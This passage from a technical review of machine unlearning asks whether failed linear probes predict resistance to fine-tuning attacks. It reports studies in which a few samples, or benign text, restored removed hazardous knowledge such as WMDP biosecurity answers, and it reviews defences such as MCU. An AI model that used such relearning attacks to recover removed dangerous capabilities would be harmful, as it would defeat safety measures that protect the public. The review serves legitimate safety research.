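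Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts through relatively superficial changes to the weights, which further training can easily reverse. Pretraining, in which a fact appears in many documents over a long period, may store it more deeply. This explanation has support from only one dataset and doesn't predict every result. In the informal rounding experiment on TOFU authors, facts added by fine-tuning and then unlearned with gradient difference largely returned once the experimenter compressed the weights.

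The finding matters for TOFU, whose facts also enter the model through fine-tuning. A method may succeed on TOFU but fail on knowledge from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained information. Having both a reference model and facts stored realistically would require pretraining models with and without those facts, which is expensive.

### Small and loosely related training sets

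The held-out-fact test uses hundreds of facts. Other work from 2024 found that much less training could restore forgotten knowledge, even on text with none of the target material.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024) called this benign relearning and demonstrated it on three unlearning benchmarks. In one case, training on public medical articles led an unlearned model to produce harmful knowledge about bioweapons. In another, training on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter led a model to reproduce passages from the books word for word. The second case is better evidence of recovery, because the medical articles might have taught the model some relevant biology, but the encyclopedia text couldn't have supplied the exact wording of long passages.

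Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, measured how little fine-tuning was enough to undo unlearning. Using Zephyr-7B, they compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which they used to train the model to refuse hazardous questions without trying to remove knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, the retain set, or general Wikipedia text. The table gives percent accuracy on the 1,273 WMDP biosecurity questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

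| Method | After unlearning or refusal training | After 5 forget-set samples | After 10 retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

New learning cannot plausibly explain the RMU results. Going from 29.9% to 61.6% means answering about 400 more questions correctly, and ten passages chosen for not covering the forgotten material can't contain 400 answers. All three models fully recovered with 1,000 retain-set samples, but a larger training set gives them more chance to learn something useful, so the small sets are stronger evidence despite the less complete recovery. Fine-tuning on ten samples also lowered each model's MMLU score by less than two points, so the attack can change a model's answers without badly damaging its general performance.

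On these figures, RMU was as easy to undo as ordinary refusal training. It hid the answers better than DPO did, but only until someone fine-tuned the model. Łucki and colleagues also cite Che and colleagues, who found that eight methods for removing capabilities, including RMU, were vulnerable to a range of existing attacks, to varying degrees.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that when fine-tuning on loosely related text restores unlearned knowledge, the text's syntax matters more than its topic, which plays only a limited role. Researchers had mostly assumed that topic was the reason. On this account, a forget set whose sentences all follow the same few patterns leads the model to suppress those patterns, and training on other sentences built the same way undoes the suppression. In the paper's experiments, varying the sentence structure of the forget set before unlearning consistently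 reduced benign relearning and made forgetting faster. An evaluation that tries only one kind of benign text may therefore miss recoverable knowledge, because fine-tuning on text with the right syntax may restore it even when fine-tuning on text about the right subject does not.

### A failed readout and a successful attack on RMU

These results make RMU the clearest test case for whether a failed linear probe rules out a fine-tuning attack. Li and colleagues' probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer of a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU. Fine-tuning on five samples was enough to bring such a model within two points of its original accuracy.

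The two experiments used the same base model and unlearning method, but they may not have used the same checkpoint (the weights saved from a training run). Łucki and colleagues attacked the RMU checkpoint that Li and colleagues released publicly, but no source confirms that Li and colleagues probed that checkpoint. Two runs with the same settings would probably behave alike, and Jang and colleagues' failed probes suggest that the null result was not specific to one run. Strictly, though, the two results can only be treated as tests of the same kind of model.

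In a second comparison, Łucki and colleagues used the same released model for the readout and the fine-tuning attack. Before fine-tuning it, they applied the logit lens to every layer and took the answer letter with the highest score. The best layer was right 31.8% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the original model. The logit lens can't adapt to a change in how the hidden states encode an answer, so it is easier to defeat than the trained probes that Li and colleagues used.

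Each pairing makes up for the other's weakness fairly well. Either the trained probes failed on a model that fine-tuning on five samples could restore, or RMU runs with the same base model vary so much that one erases knowledge deeply and another barely at all, and nobody has reported such variation. Deeb and Roger also ran the held-out-fact test on the released checkpoint to check their own version of RMU, and they describe their results on other models as similar to those on Llama 3. Linear probes can therefore fail on an RMU model whose forgotten knowledge returns after very little training, so a failed probe does not rule out fine-tuning attacks.

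According to Łucki and colleagues, the WMDP paper reported that fine-tuning on the entire forget set could restore the hazardous knowledge. That experiment did not show how much the model had relearned from the forget set. Later tests with a handful of samples or with held-out facts largely answered that question. Łucki and colleagues also raised the released model's accuracy to 64.7% without changing its weights, by removing certain directions from its hidden states as it ran.

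RMU left the later layers intact, so fine-tuning only has to stop the three altered layers from producing abnormal hidden states. That takes far less information than teaching the model several hundred facts.

### Why relearning is so fast

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set, recorded the MLP output in every layer, and applied principal component analysis. The analysis finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. A few dominant components account for nearly all the variation, and thousands of minor ones share the rest.

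Xiao and colleagues then tracked what happened along each direction $v_k$. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the vectors for the same input in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning. The fraction of the unlearning change that relearning reverses is

$$\text{fraction reversed}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r) \cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o) \cdot v_k}$$

Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly altered the dominant components, and that relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. For example, if a component starts at 10, falls to 2 after unlearning and climbs back to 9.2, relearning has reversed $7.2/8$, or 90%, of the change. Changes along minor components were much smaller but lasted better. The pattern appeared with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output on forget-set text to be at right angles to its original output.

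Their theory gives a formula for the speed of recovery. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T_r$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant, then

$$\text{fraction reversed}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 4.5% of the change along the second, and reaching 99% there would take 100 times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues give a second reason minor components recover poorly. Dominant components reflect what many texts share, including topic and syntax, so training examples push them in a consistent direction. Minor components reflect what is specific to each text, so the pushes from different examples tend to cancel.

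This is consistent with the held-out-fact test and with benign relearning. If unlearning mainly changes features that the whole forget set shares, then training on part of that set, or on other text with the same features, will also reverse the change for facts that weren't in the training data. The gate model is the extreme case, in which all the facts share one parameter. Shared features may also explain why an attack needs so few examples, since a handful is enough to identify a shared direction.

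The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that a training step on one example shifts the vectors for all other examples by the same amount in the same direction. If this were exactly true, unlearning would add one common vector to every hidden state at a given layer, and a linear probe could cancel it by adjusting its intercept. So the theory cannot explain why linear probes fail on RMU models. It also describes only how far the vectors move back, and they could return most of the way without the model regaining any particular fact.

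### Unlearning along the minor components

Xiao and colleagues turned the account into a defence called minor component unlearning (MCU). Before computing the unlearning loss, it removes the dominant part of each vector:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

Here $v_0$ points along the average vector for the forget set, and the other $v_k$ are the leading principal components. The loss then depends only on what remains, so training has to concentrate its changes there. Xiao and colleagues set $K$ to 32 for the cybersecurity questions and the Years dataset, and to 8 for the biosecurity questions.

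They ran Deeb and Roger's held-out-fact attack on MCU alone and on MCU added to collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an earlier technique that filters common directions out of each unlearning update. They compared MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a rival defence that optimises for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. The attacker trained on the material for about 162 of the 203 cybersecurity questions and about 115 of the 144 biosecurity questions in the forget sets. Accuracy is the average probability, in percent, that the model gives to the correct option. Each cell shows the score after unlearning, then after the attack.

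| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity (originally 57.6) | Biosecurity (originally 64.0) | Years (originally 68.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1, 57.0 | 29.0, 69.0 | 46.1, 64.0 |
| NPO | 23.9, 57.1 | 25.9, 66.7 | 27.9, 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7, 54.6 | 26.7, 49.8 | 33.0, 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8, 53.9 | 28.0, 48.7 | 30.8, 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7, 43.3 | 32.2, 39.5 | 31.7, 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3, 55.8 | 29.9, 58.8 | 27.0, 51.5 |
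| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2, 37.2 | 22.1, 29.7 | 32.7, 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2, 28.5 | 25.9, 31.4 | 26.6, 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9, 31.6 | 22.8, 26.4 | 25.9, 30.9 |

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all failed again, on a newer model than Deeb and Roger's and with smaller forget sets. The RMU model recovered least on biosecurity, but RMU had also reduced its MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, so general damage may account for part of the gap. After gradient ascent and NPO, the biosecurity scores ended up above the original model's 64.0%, so training on $T$ must have done more than restore lost performance, perhaps just by making the models more confident in multiple-choice answers. Deeb and Roger account for this in their recovery rate by giving the original model the same training. Xiao and colleagues report the original model's score only without that training,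 so dividing the retrained models' scores by it would overstate recovery.

The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU resisted the attack far better, with scores between 26% and 32% afterward and almost no loss on MMLU. To test whether the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues also tried removing 32 intermediate or 32 random components instead of the dominant ones. On cybersecurity, the score after the attack was about 37% with these alternatives, compared with 31.6% when the dominant components were removed. This supports their account, because if removing any set of directions from the loss were enough, all three choices would have worked equally well.

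However, the dominant components don't fully explain resistance to relearning. Adding MCU to RMU alone made little difference on the two WMDP sets, and most of the improvement came with CIR. Xiao and colleagues found that changes were equally concentrated in dominant components after MLP Breaking with or without CIR, yet the attack recovered far less cybersecurity knowledge with CIR. They explain CIR separately, as a filter that favours weight changes that relearning reverses slowly. SAM also beat MCU on cybersecurity when each was added to MLP Breaking and CIR, though MCU did better on the other two datasets.

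The test sets were also small. A fifth of 144 questions is about 29, so one question changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, about as much as adding MCU changed the result for MLP Breaking with CIR on biosecurity. Similar gains on other data make chance a less likely explanation. When Xiao and colleagues compared versions with almost the same accuracy after unlearning, adding MCU lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biosecurity. MCU also reduced how much accuracy rose after the attack for Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, two models from other developers.

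Xiao and colleagues then tried a stronger attack, which uses both $T$ and the original model to train the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal vectors. The attack raised cybersecurity accuracy only from 25.8% to 28.7% in the model unlearned with MCU, compared with a rise from 25.2% to 58.6% in the model unlearned with gradient ascent.

Resistance to both attacks is good evidence that the knowledge is hard to retrieve by fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that the weights no longer contain it. Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that changes to minor components persist partly because relearning reverses them slowly, and an attacker with more time or different data might recover more. They did not test MCU against prompts designed to extract forgotten knowledge or against quantization, which, without any training, restored much of what other methods had hidden.

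## Whether probe results predict resistance to fine-tuning

A failed linear probe can't prove that an unlearned model will resist fine-tuning, but it might still make resistance more likely. That depends on how often a null turns up in models that resist and in models that don't. Let $N$ stand for a linear-probe null and $R$ for resistance to a given fine-tuning attack. By Bayes' rule, the odds of resistance after a null are

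$$\frac{P(R \mid N)}{P(\text{not } R \mid N)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(N \mid R)}{P(N \mid \text{not } R)}$$

Suppose half of a group of unlearned models resist a fine-tuning attack. If a linear probe fails on 90% of the resistant models and 10% of the others, a failed probe raises the probability that a model is resistant from 50% to 90%. If the probe fails on 90% of both groups, the probability stays at 50%. Estimating these rates requires running both the probe and the attack on the same models, which few studies have done.

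### Readable knowledge that came back

Lynch and colleagues tested the Harry Potter model with both linear probes and fine-tuning. They used GPT-4 to build 1,239 trivia questions and fitted one linear probe per layer to the hidden state at the last token. Probes on the unlearned model did slightly worse than those on the original only when the wrong answers were more plausible. For fine-tuning, they trained a small set of added weights on excerpts from the first three books, then tested the model's familiarity with the whole series. Fine-tuning largely restored that familiarity, though the original model still scored higher after the same training.

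The probe added little here because trivia questions had already shown that the unlearned model retained the knowledge. It did nearly as well as the original model on two-choice questions and better on short-answer ones. Unlearning had trained it to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary in running text, and the familiarity score depends on that vocabulary.

*Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 study of models that write code, covers more unlearning methods. These models memorise how to call software libraries, and developers may want them to forget deprecated calls. The study applied four methods, including gradient ascent, to compressed models with around 7 billion parameters. At every checkpoint, linear probes distinguished deprecated from current usage as well as they did on the original model. A small amount of fine-tuning then brought the deprecated calls back, in two model families and for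 two libraries. Both results would be stronger with a reference model that had never seen the deprecated calls, because the probes may be detecting differences in the text of old and new calls, and the fine-tuning may be teaching the calling pattern anew from a few examples.

Probes can also succeed when a model's outputs have fallen to chance. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) trained Llama-2 7B to forget skills by fine-tuning it on random answers to two-choice questions. On some tasks, such as the reading comprehension test BoolQ, accuracy on new questions fell to 50%. On others the model forgot little, and it still answered 86% of new questions correctly on an easy science test. A linear probe that judged whether an answer was right did about as well after this training as before it. The researchers later retrained the models on correct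 answers, but only to compare the order in which examples were learned and forgotten, so the study doesn't show how much of the recovery was restored skill rather than new learning.

### When the probe is already an attack

The last layer of an image classifier is a linear classifier applied to the hidden state. Fitting a linear probe to that hidden state therefore amounts to fine-tuning the last layer with everything else frozen, so a successful probe is already a successful fine-tuning attack.

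Gao, Unal and colleagues tested several unlearning methods this way in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026). The table gives percent accuracy on the forgotten classes, first for the network's own output and then for a linear probe trained on all classes. NegGrad+ works like gradient difference. SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. UNSIR damages the network with noise designed to raise its error on the forgotten class, then repairs it by training on retained data.

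| Network | CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0, 94.0 | 66.0, 66.1 |
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0, 77.4 | 0.0, 30.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0, 92.5 | 1.0, 57.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0, 92.6 | 3.4, 56.5 |
| UNSIR | 0.5, 85.3 | 9.7, 61.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.0, 74.8 | 5.5, 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0, 67.1 | 0.0, 54.7 |

Gao and colleagues explain the gap between output and probe by a mismatch between the last layer and the hidden states. In a thoroughly trained classifier, the hidden states of each class $k$ gather around their average $\mu_k$ (measured from the average over all classes), and the last layer's weights for that class, $w_k$, point in the same direction. The paper proves that if the averages stay fixed, gradient ascent on class $k$ turns its weights around:

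$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The weights now point directly away from images of the forgotten class, so the model always predicts another class. Refitting the last layer reverses this. Gao and colleagues confirmed that changing only the last layer is enough to pass the usual test. With random labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to zero, even though the hidden states were exactly those of the original model. Accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly better than when they updated the whole network.

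As in the earlier image studies, the probe also did well on the retrained network, scoring 77.4% on CIFAR-10. Yong and colleagues' retrained network scored only 45.1% in a similar test on the same dataset, so unlearned networks have to be compared with a retrained network from the same study. On CIFAR-10, the probe shows no clear excess over the retrained network for SCRUB or NegGrad+, but on Tiny-ImageNet both score more than 24 points above it. The same method can therefore pass on one dataset and fail on another, and the Tiny-ImageNet results are the better evidence that the networks kept something from their earlier training.

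An attacker may not even need to train the last layer. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, noticed that images of a forgotten class stay clustered in the hidden states of unlearned networks. Their attack averages the hidden states of a few such images to get a prototype $p_c$ for the class, then assigns new images to the nearest prototype. This is a linear readout, because for a hidden state $h$

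$$\lVert h - p_c \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,h \cdot p_c + \lVert p_c \rVert^2$$

and the first term is the same for every class. The attacker can therefore write the prototype straight into the last layer, with weights $2p_c$ and intercept $-\lVert p_c \rVert^2$, and blend it with the old weights to protect accuracy on the other classes. The attack restored forgotten classes across several unlearning methods, and even a single image could be enough.

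Ha and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, training the unlearned networks for one epoch on a few forgotten images. Accuracy on the class recovered in only one case, and there the attack badly damaged the rest of the network. Fine-tuning mostly failed even though the class was still readable, but one epoch on a few images is a weak attack, and the prototype result shows that the networks were not secure.

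In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) carried out the attack without real images. They drew random vectors in the space of hidden states and classified them with the network's last layer. Vectors that the last layer confidently assigned to a retained class kept that label, and the least confident ones got the label of the forgotten class. They then retrained only the last layer. They prove that, apart from an approximation error, such a training step helps the network relearn the forgotten class if the average of the vectors given that label points in broadly the same direction as the average of the class's real hidden states.

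Dehghani and colleagues also ran this attack on networks retrained without the forgotten class, and only some of the unlearning methods left the class more recoverable than retraining did. So although the attack can't teach a network what the class looks like, its success doesn't by itself show that unlearning left the structure in place. The attack probably works on retrained networks because images from an unfamiliar class tend to get low-confidence predictions, and when only one class is missing, an image that fits none of the others is likely to belong to it. An attacker couldn't recover a thousand separate facts about viruses this way.

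### The four combinations

The table sorts these studies by whether a linear readout worked and whether fine-tuning restored what the model was meant to forget.

| | Fine-tuning restores it | Fine-tuning fails or is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout succeeds | The Harry Potter model (Lynch and colleagues); code models (*Suppression is not Deletion*); image classifiers with a retrained last layer (Gao and colleagues, Dehghani and colleagues) | Image classifiers after one epoch on a few images (Ha and colleagues) |
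| Linear readout fails | RMU on Zephyr-7B | No clear case in these studies |

There is much evidence only for cases where both readout and recovery succeed, and the image results among them come from a single measurement that counts as both tests. RMU is the only language-model method with good evidence that readout failed before recovery succeeded. SCRUB may be a second example, among image classifiers, but in Yong and colleagues' test the model relearned the forgotten class only by losing accuracy on every other class.

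The published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers often probe an unlearned model because they suspect that the method failed, and finding readable knowledge makes a clearer story for a paper than finding nothing. Counting papers would therefore give a poor estimate of the rates in Bayes' rule.

The kind of unlearning method seems to matter more than the number. Random labels and the Harry Potter training mainly target the model's outputs and leave its hidden states readable, so a null probe result from a method of this kind would be unusual and worth taking seriously. RMU targets the hidden states, so one would expect a null result whether or not the knowledge survives in the weights.

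### Models that resist relearning

Filling the empty combination requires models that resist fine-tuning. One approach is never to teach the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and argued that this makes open models resistant to tampering. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead starts from an ordinary unlearned model and trains a fresh network, or one whose weights are partly noise, to imitate its outputs. The new network then has little opportunity to inherit knowledge that remains in the old weights but doesn't appear in the outputs.

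In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) built removal into the architecture. They trained a model with one billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each MLP, 500 backbone neurons are active for every article. The articles also share a pool of 8,000 neurons, called sinks. For each article, a pseudo-random generator chooses 100 sinks to activate, based on the article's title. Two articles share an average of $100 \times 100 / 8000 = 1.25$ sinks.

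The model tends to store facts found in only one article in that article's sinks, because updates there meet little interference from other articles. It stores facts repeated across articles in the backbone. To make the model forget an article, the operator keeps that article's sinks off. Ghosal and colleagues found that the model then lost most facts unique to the article and kept the shared ones, much like a model retrained without the article. Both models retained some facts unique to the article because they could be inferred from related material. Gradient ascent and NPO degraded shared facts about as fast as unique ones. In a second experiment, on the Harry Potter books, unlearning by switching off the sinks withstood a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

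A model can resist fine-tuning in this way while its weights still hold the facts. Like the closed gate described earlier, a switched-off sink gets no gradient during fine-tuning because its output is multiplied by zero. Yet anyone who has the weights and the article's title can regenerate the selection and switch the sinks back on. A probe might well fail on the model with its sinks off, and fine-tuning might fail too, even though switching the sinks on would restore the facts. Ghosal and colleagues also describe a permanent version that sets the sinks' weights to zero. This prevents recovery by switching the sinks back on, but each sink serves about 75,000 articles, so many deletions would gradually degrade what the sinks store for the others.

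These designs have relearning results, but they can't fill the table's empty combination without linear-probe scores from the same models. Scores for models trained on filtered data would be especially useful because, if the filter caught everything, such a model is itself a retrained reference, which studies of RMU on the WMDP questions have lacked. Probe results for distilled models are harder to predict. In Rupa and Andy's memorisation experiment, a probe still worked on a student that had imitated a clean teacher, but that student started from weights that had memorised the secrets.

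### Fast suppression and slow drift

Readability and recoverability can also change over time within a single model. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked both while fine-tuning small transformers on only part of what the models had learned. The fine-tuning had no unlearning objective, so anything the models lost was a side effect.

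Their main experiments used an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. After pretraining models on the whole grammar, they deleted half of the expansion rules and fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only the rest. The models quickly stopped generating the deleted forms. But for a long time afterwards, replacing a permitted form in the input with its deleted synonym barely changed the hidden state, so the models still represented the deleted forms much like their permitted synonyms. This similarity faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Linear probes showed the same pattern.

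The two processes have different causes. Adam, the training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. When the steps all push in one direction, a weight moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. When they point in random directions, most of the movement cancels and the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

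$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make a steady change take three times as long and a random one nine times as long. Suppression of the deleted forms slowed as expected for a steady change, and the change in hidden states slowed as expected for a random one. Luo and colleagues conclude that training directly changes the outputs, while the hidden states decay through accumulated noise. Pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values slowed or prevented this decay, and strong weight decay sped it up.

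In a more realistic experiment, Luo and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but the difference between real and scrambled French sentences began to fade from its hidden states only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately when the researchers put it back into the training data before that point, but relearned it much less easily when they did so after it. They found a similar pattern with English and Turkish.

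This is the best available evidence that knowledge can become both unreadable and unrecoverable. It also suggests why the knowledge in so many unlearned models remains readable and recoverable, since a short training run may suppress the behaviour long before random drift alters the knowledge behind it. But the measure used on the bilingual model compared real with scrambled sentences and was not a linear probe. A whole language is also very different from an isolated fact, and a model can relearn a language from almost any text written in it.

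How the hidden states became unreadable matters even more. Random drift spreads through all the weights, so by the time the probe fails, the drift has probably also damaged the computations needed to restore the hidden states. RMU makes the probe fail in a few hundred steps and alters only a few layers, though the hidden states may be just as unreadable as after drift.

### Linear structure and generalisation

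*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) examines a related question in models that had not undergone unlearning. Suppose a model has learned that Paris and Munich are both in Europe. Fine-tuning then teaches it that the emblem of Paris in an invented novel is a crab, along with emblems for other places. Every European place in the fine-tuning data gets a crab and every Asian place a zebra, but the data never states this rule. If the model then gives a crab to Munich, which was not in the data, it must have used what it had already learned about continents.

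The researchers tried this with 70 relations, such as a company's headquarters or a town's official language, in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read each relation's answers from the hidden state at the subject's name. Within each model, the correlation between this score and accuracy on the new labels for held-out subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the model's recall of the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. Recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74.

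The fine-tuned models' errors also matched the probe's top answers more often than chance. When a model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, the researchers translated the label back into "Asia" and checked whether the probe had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. This makes it more likely that fine-tuning builds on the same linear structure that the probe reads.

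Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment on synthetic biographies, which resembles the held-out-fact test, also links linear readability to extraction by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning extracted facts when the hidden state at a person's name encoded them nearly linearly. This does not establish that removing linear readability will protect forgotten facts from a fine-tuning attack.

Two differences make that inference weak. First, Mehri and Schütze tested whether a model could attach new labels to groups it already had, so every held-out subject shared an answer with subjects in the training data. Deeb and Roger's attack must recover facts whose answers are independent of the training facts. Second, low readability can have different causes. In an ordinary model, a relation may be hard to read because pretraining never organised it that way, and a short fine-tuning run can't easily reorganise it. In an unlearned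 model, the organisation may remain, hidden by a disturbance that the first few training steps remove. RMU's rapid recovery after a failed probe fits that explanation.

The correlation therefore supports a narrower prediction about unlearning, that fine-tuning should recover facts that were easy to decode linearly in the original model sooner than facts that were never linearly decodable. Researchers could test this by probing the original model, grouping the facts in the forget set by probe accuracy, and comparing how quickly fine-tuning the unlearned model recovers each group. Probe accuracy before unlearning may predict recovery better than probe accuracy afterwards.

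### A cheap first screen

A linear probe is still attractive as a first test because it takes so little compute. The researcher runs the model once over a few thousand labelled questions and fits a logistic regression at each layer. A serious fine-tuning attack needs many training runs with different data, learning rates and durations, and the researcher must repeat them whenever the unlearning method changes.

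The screen works well for rejecting methods. If the probe clearly beats a suitable reference on held-out facts, information about the forget set survives and there is little reason to run an attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, this rule would have rejected all five unlearning methods in the table above after fine-tuning only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, it would have passed SCRUB and NegGrad+, which is acceptable as long as a null result is used only to select methods for harder tests.

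The screen loses its value once developers optimise against it. Gao and colleagues' own remedy, for example, fixes the last layer's weights at the class averages during unlearning, so that unlearning has to change the hidden states rather than rotate those weights. Combined with UNSIR on CIFAR-10, this cut the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class to 31.2% and left its accuracy on the other classes at 91.6%. Combined with random labels, it barely worked, and the network itself still classified 80.7% of the forgotten images correctly.

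Gao and colleagues count a probe score below that of the retrained network as an improvement. But a network that had never seen the class would score about 77%, so a score of 31% suggests that unlearning has moved the representations of these images somewhere unusual. That may be harder to reverse than a change to the last layer, or a little fine-tuning may undo it. The probe can't distinguish these two cases, because the training targeted almost the same quantity the probe measures.

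Ha and colleagues defend against their own attack by scattering the hidden states of the forgotten class as widely as possible, so that a few examples no longer give a useful average. But as the example of unequal spread showed, a nonlinear classifier can easily recognise a class that is spread more widely than the others, even when a linear one cannot.

Training against the probe makes it fail more often on models that fine-tuning can still restore. As that failure rate approaches the rate among resistant models, a failed probe stops being evidence of resistance. Developers can keep the probe useful for longer by holding back some layers, token positions and prompts from unlearning and probing only those, but a method that disturbs one layer will usually disturb every later layer, as RMU did.
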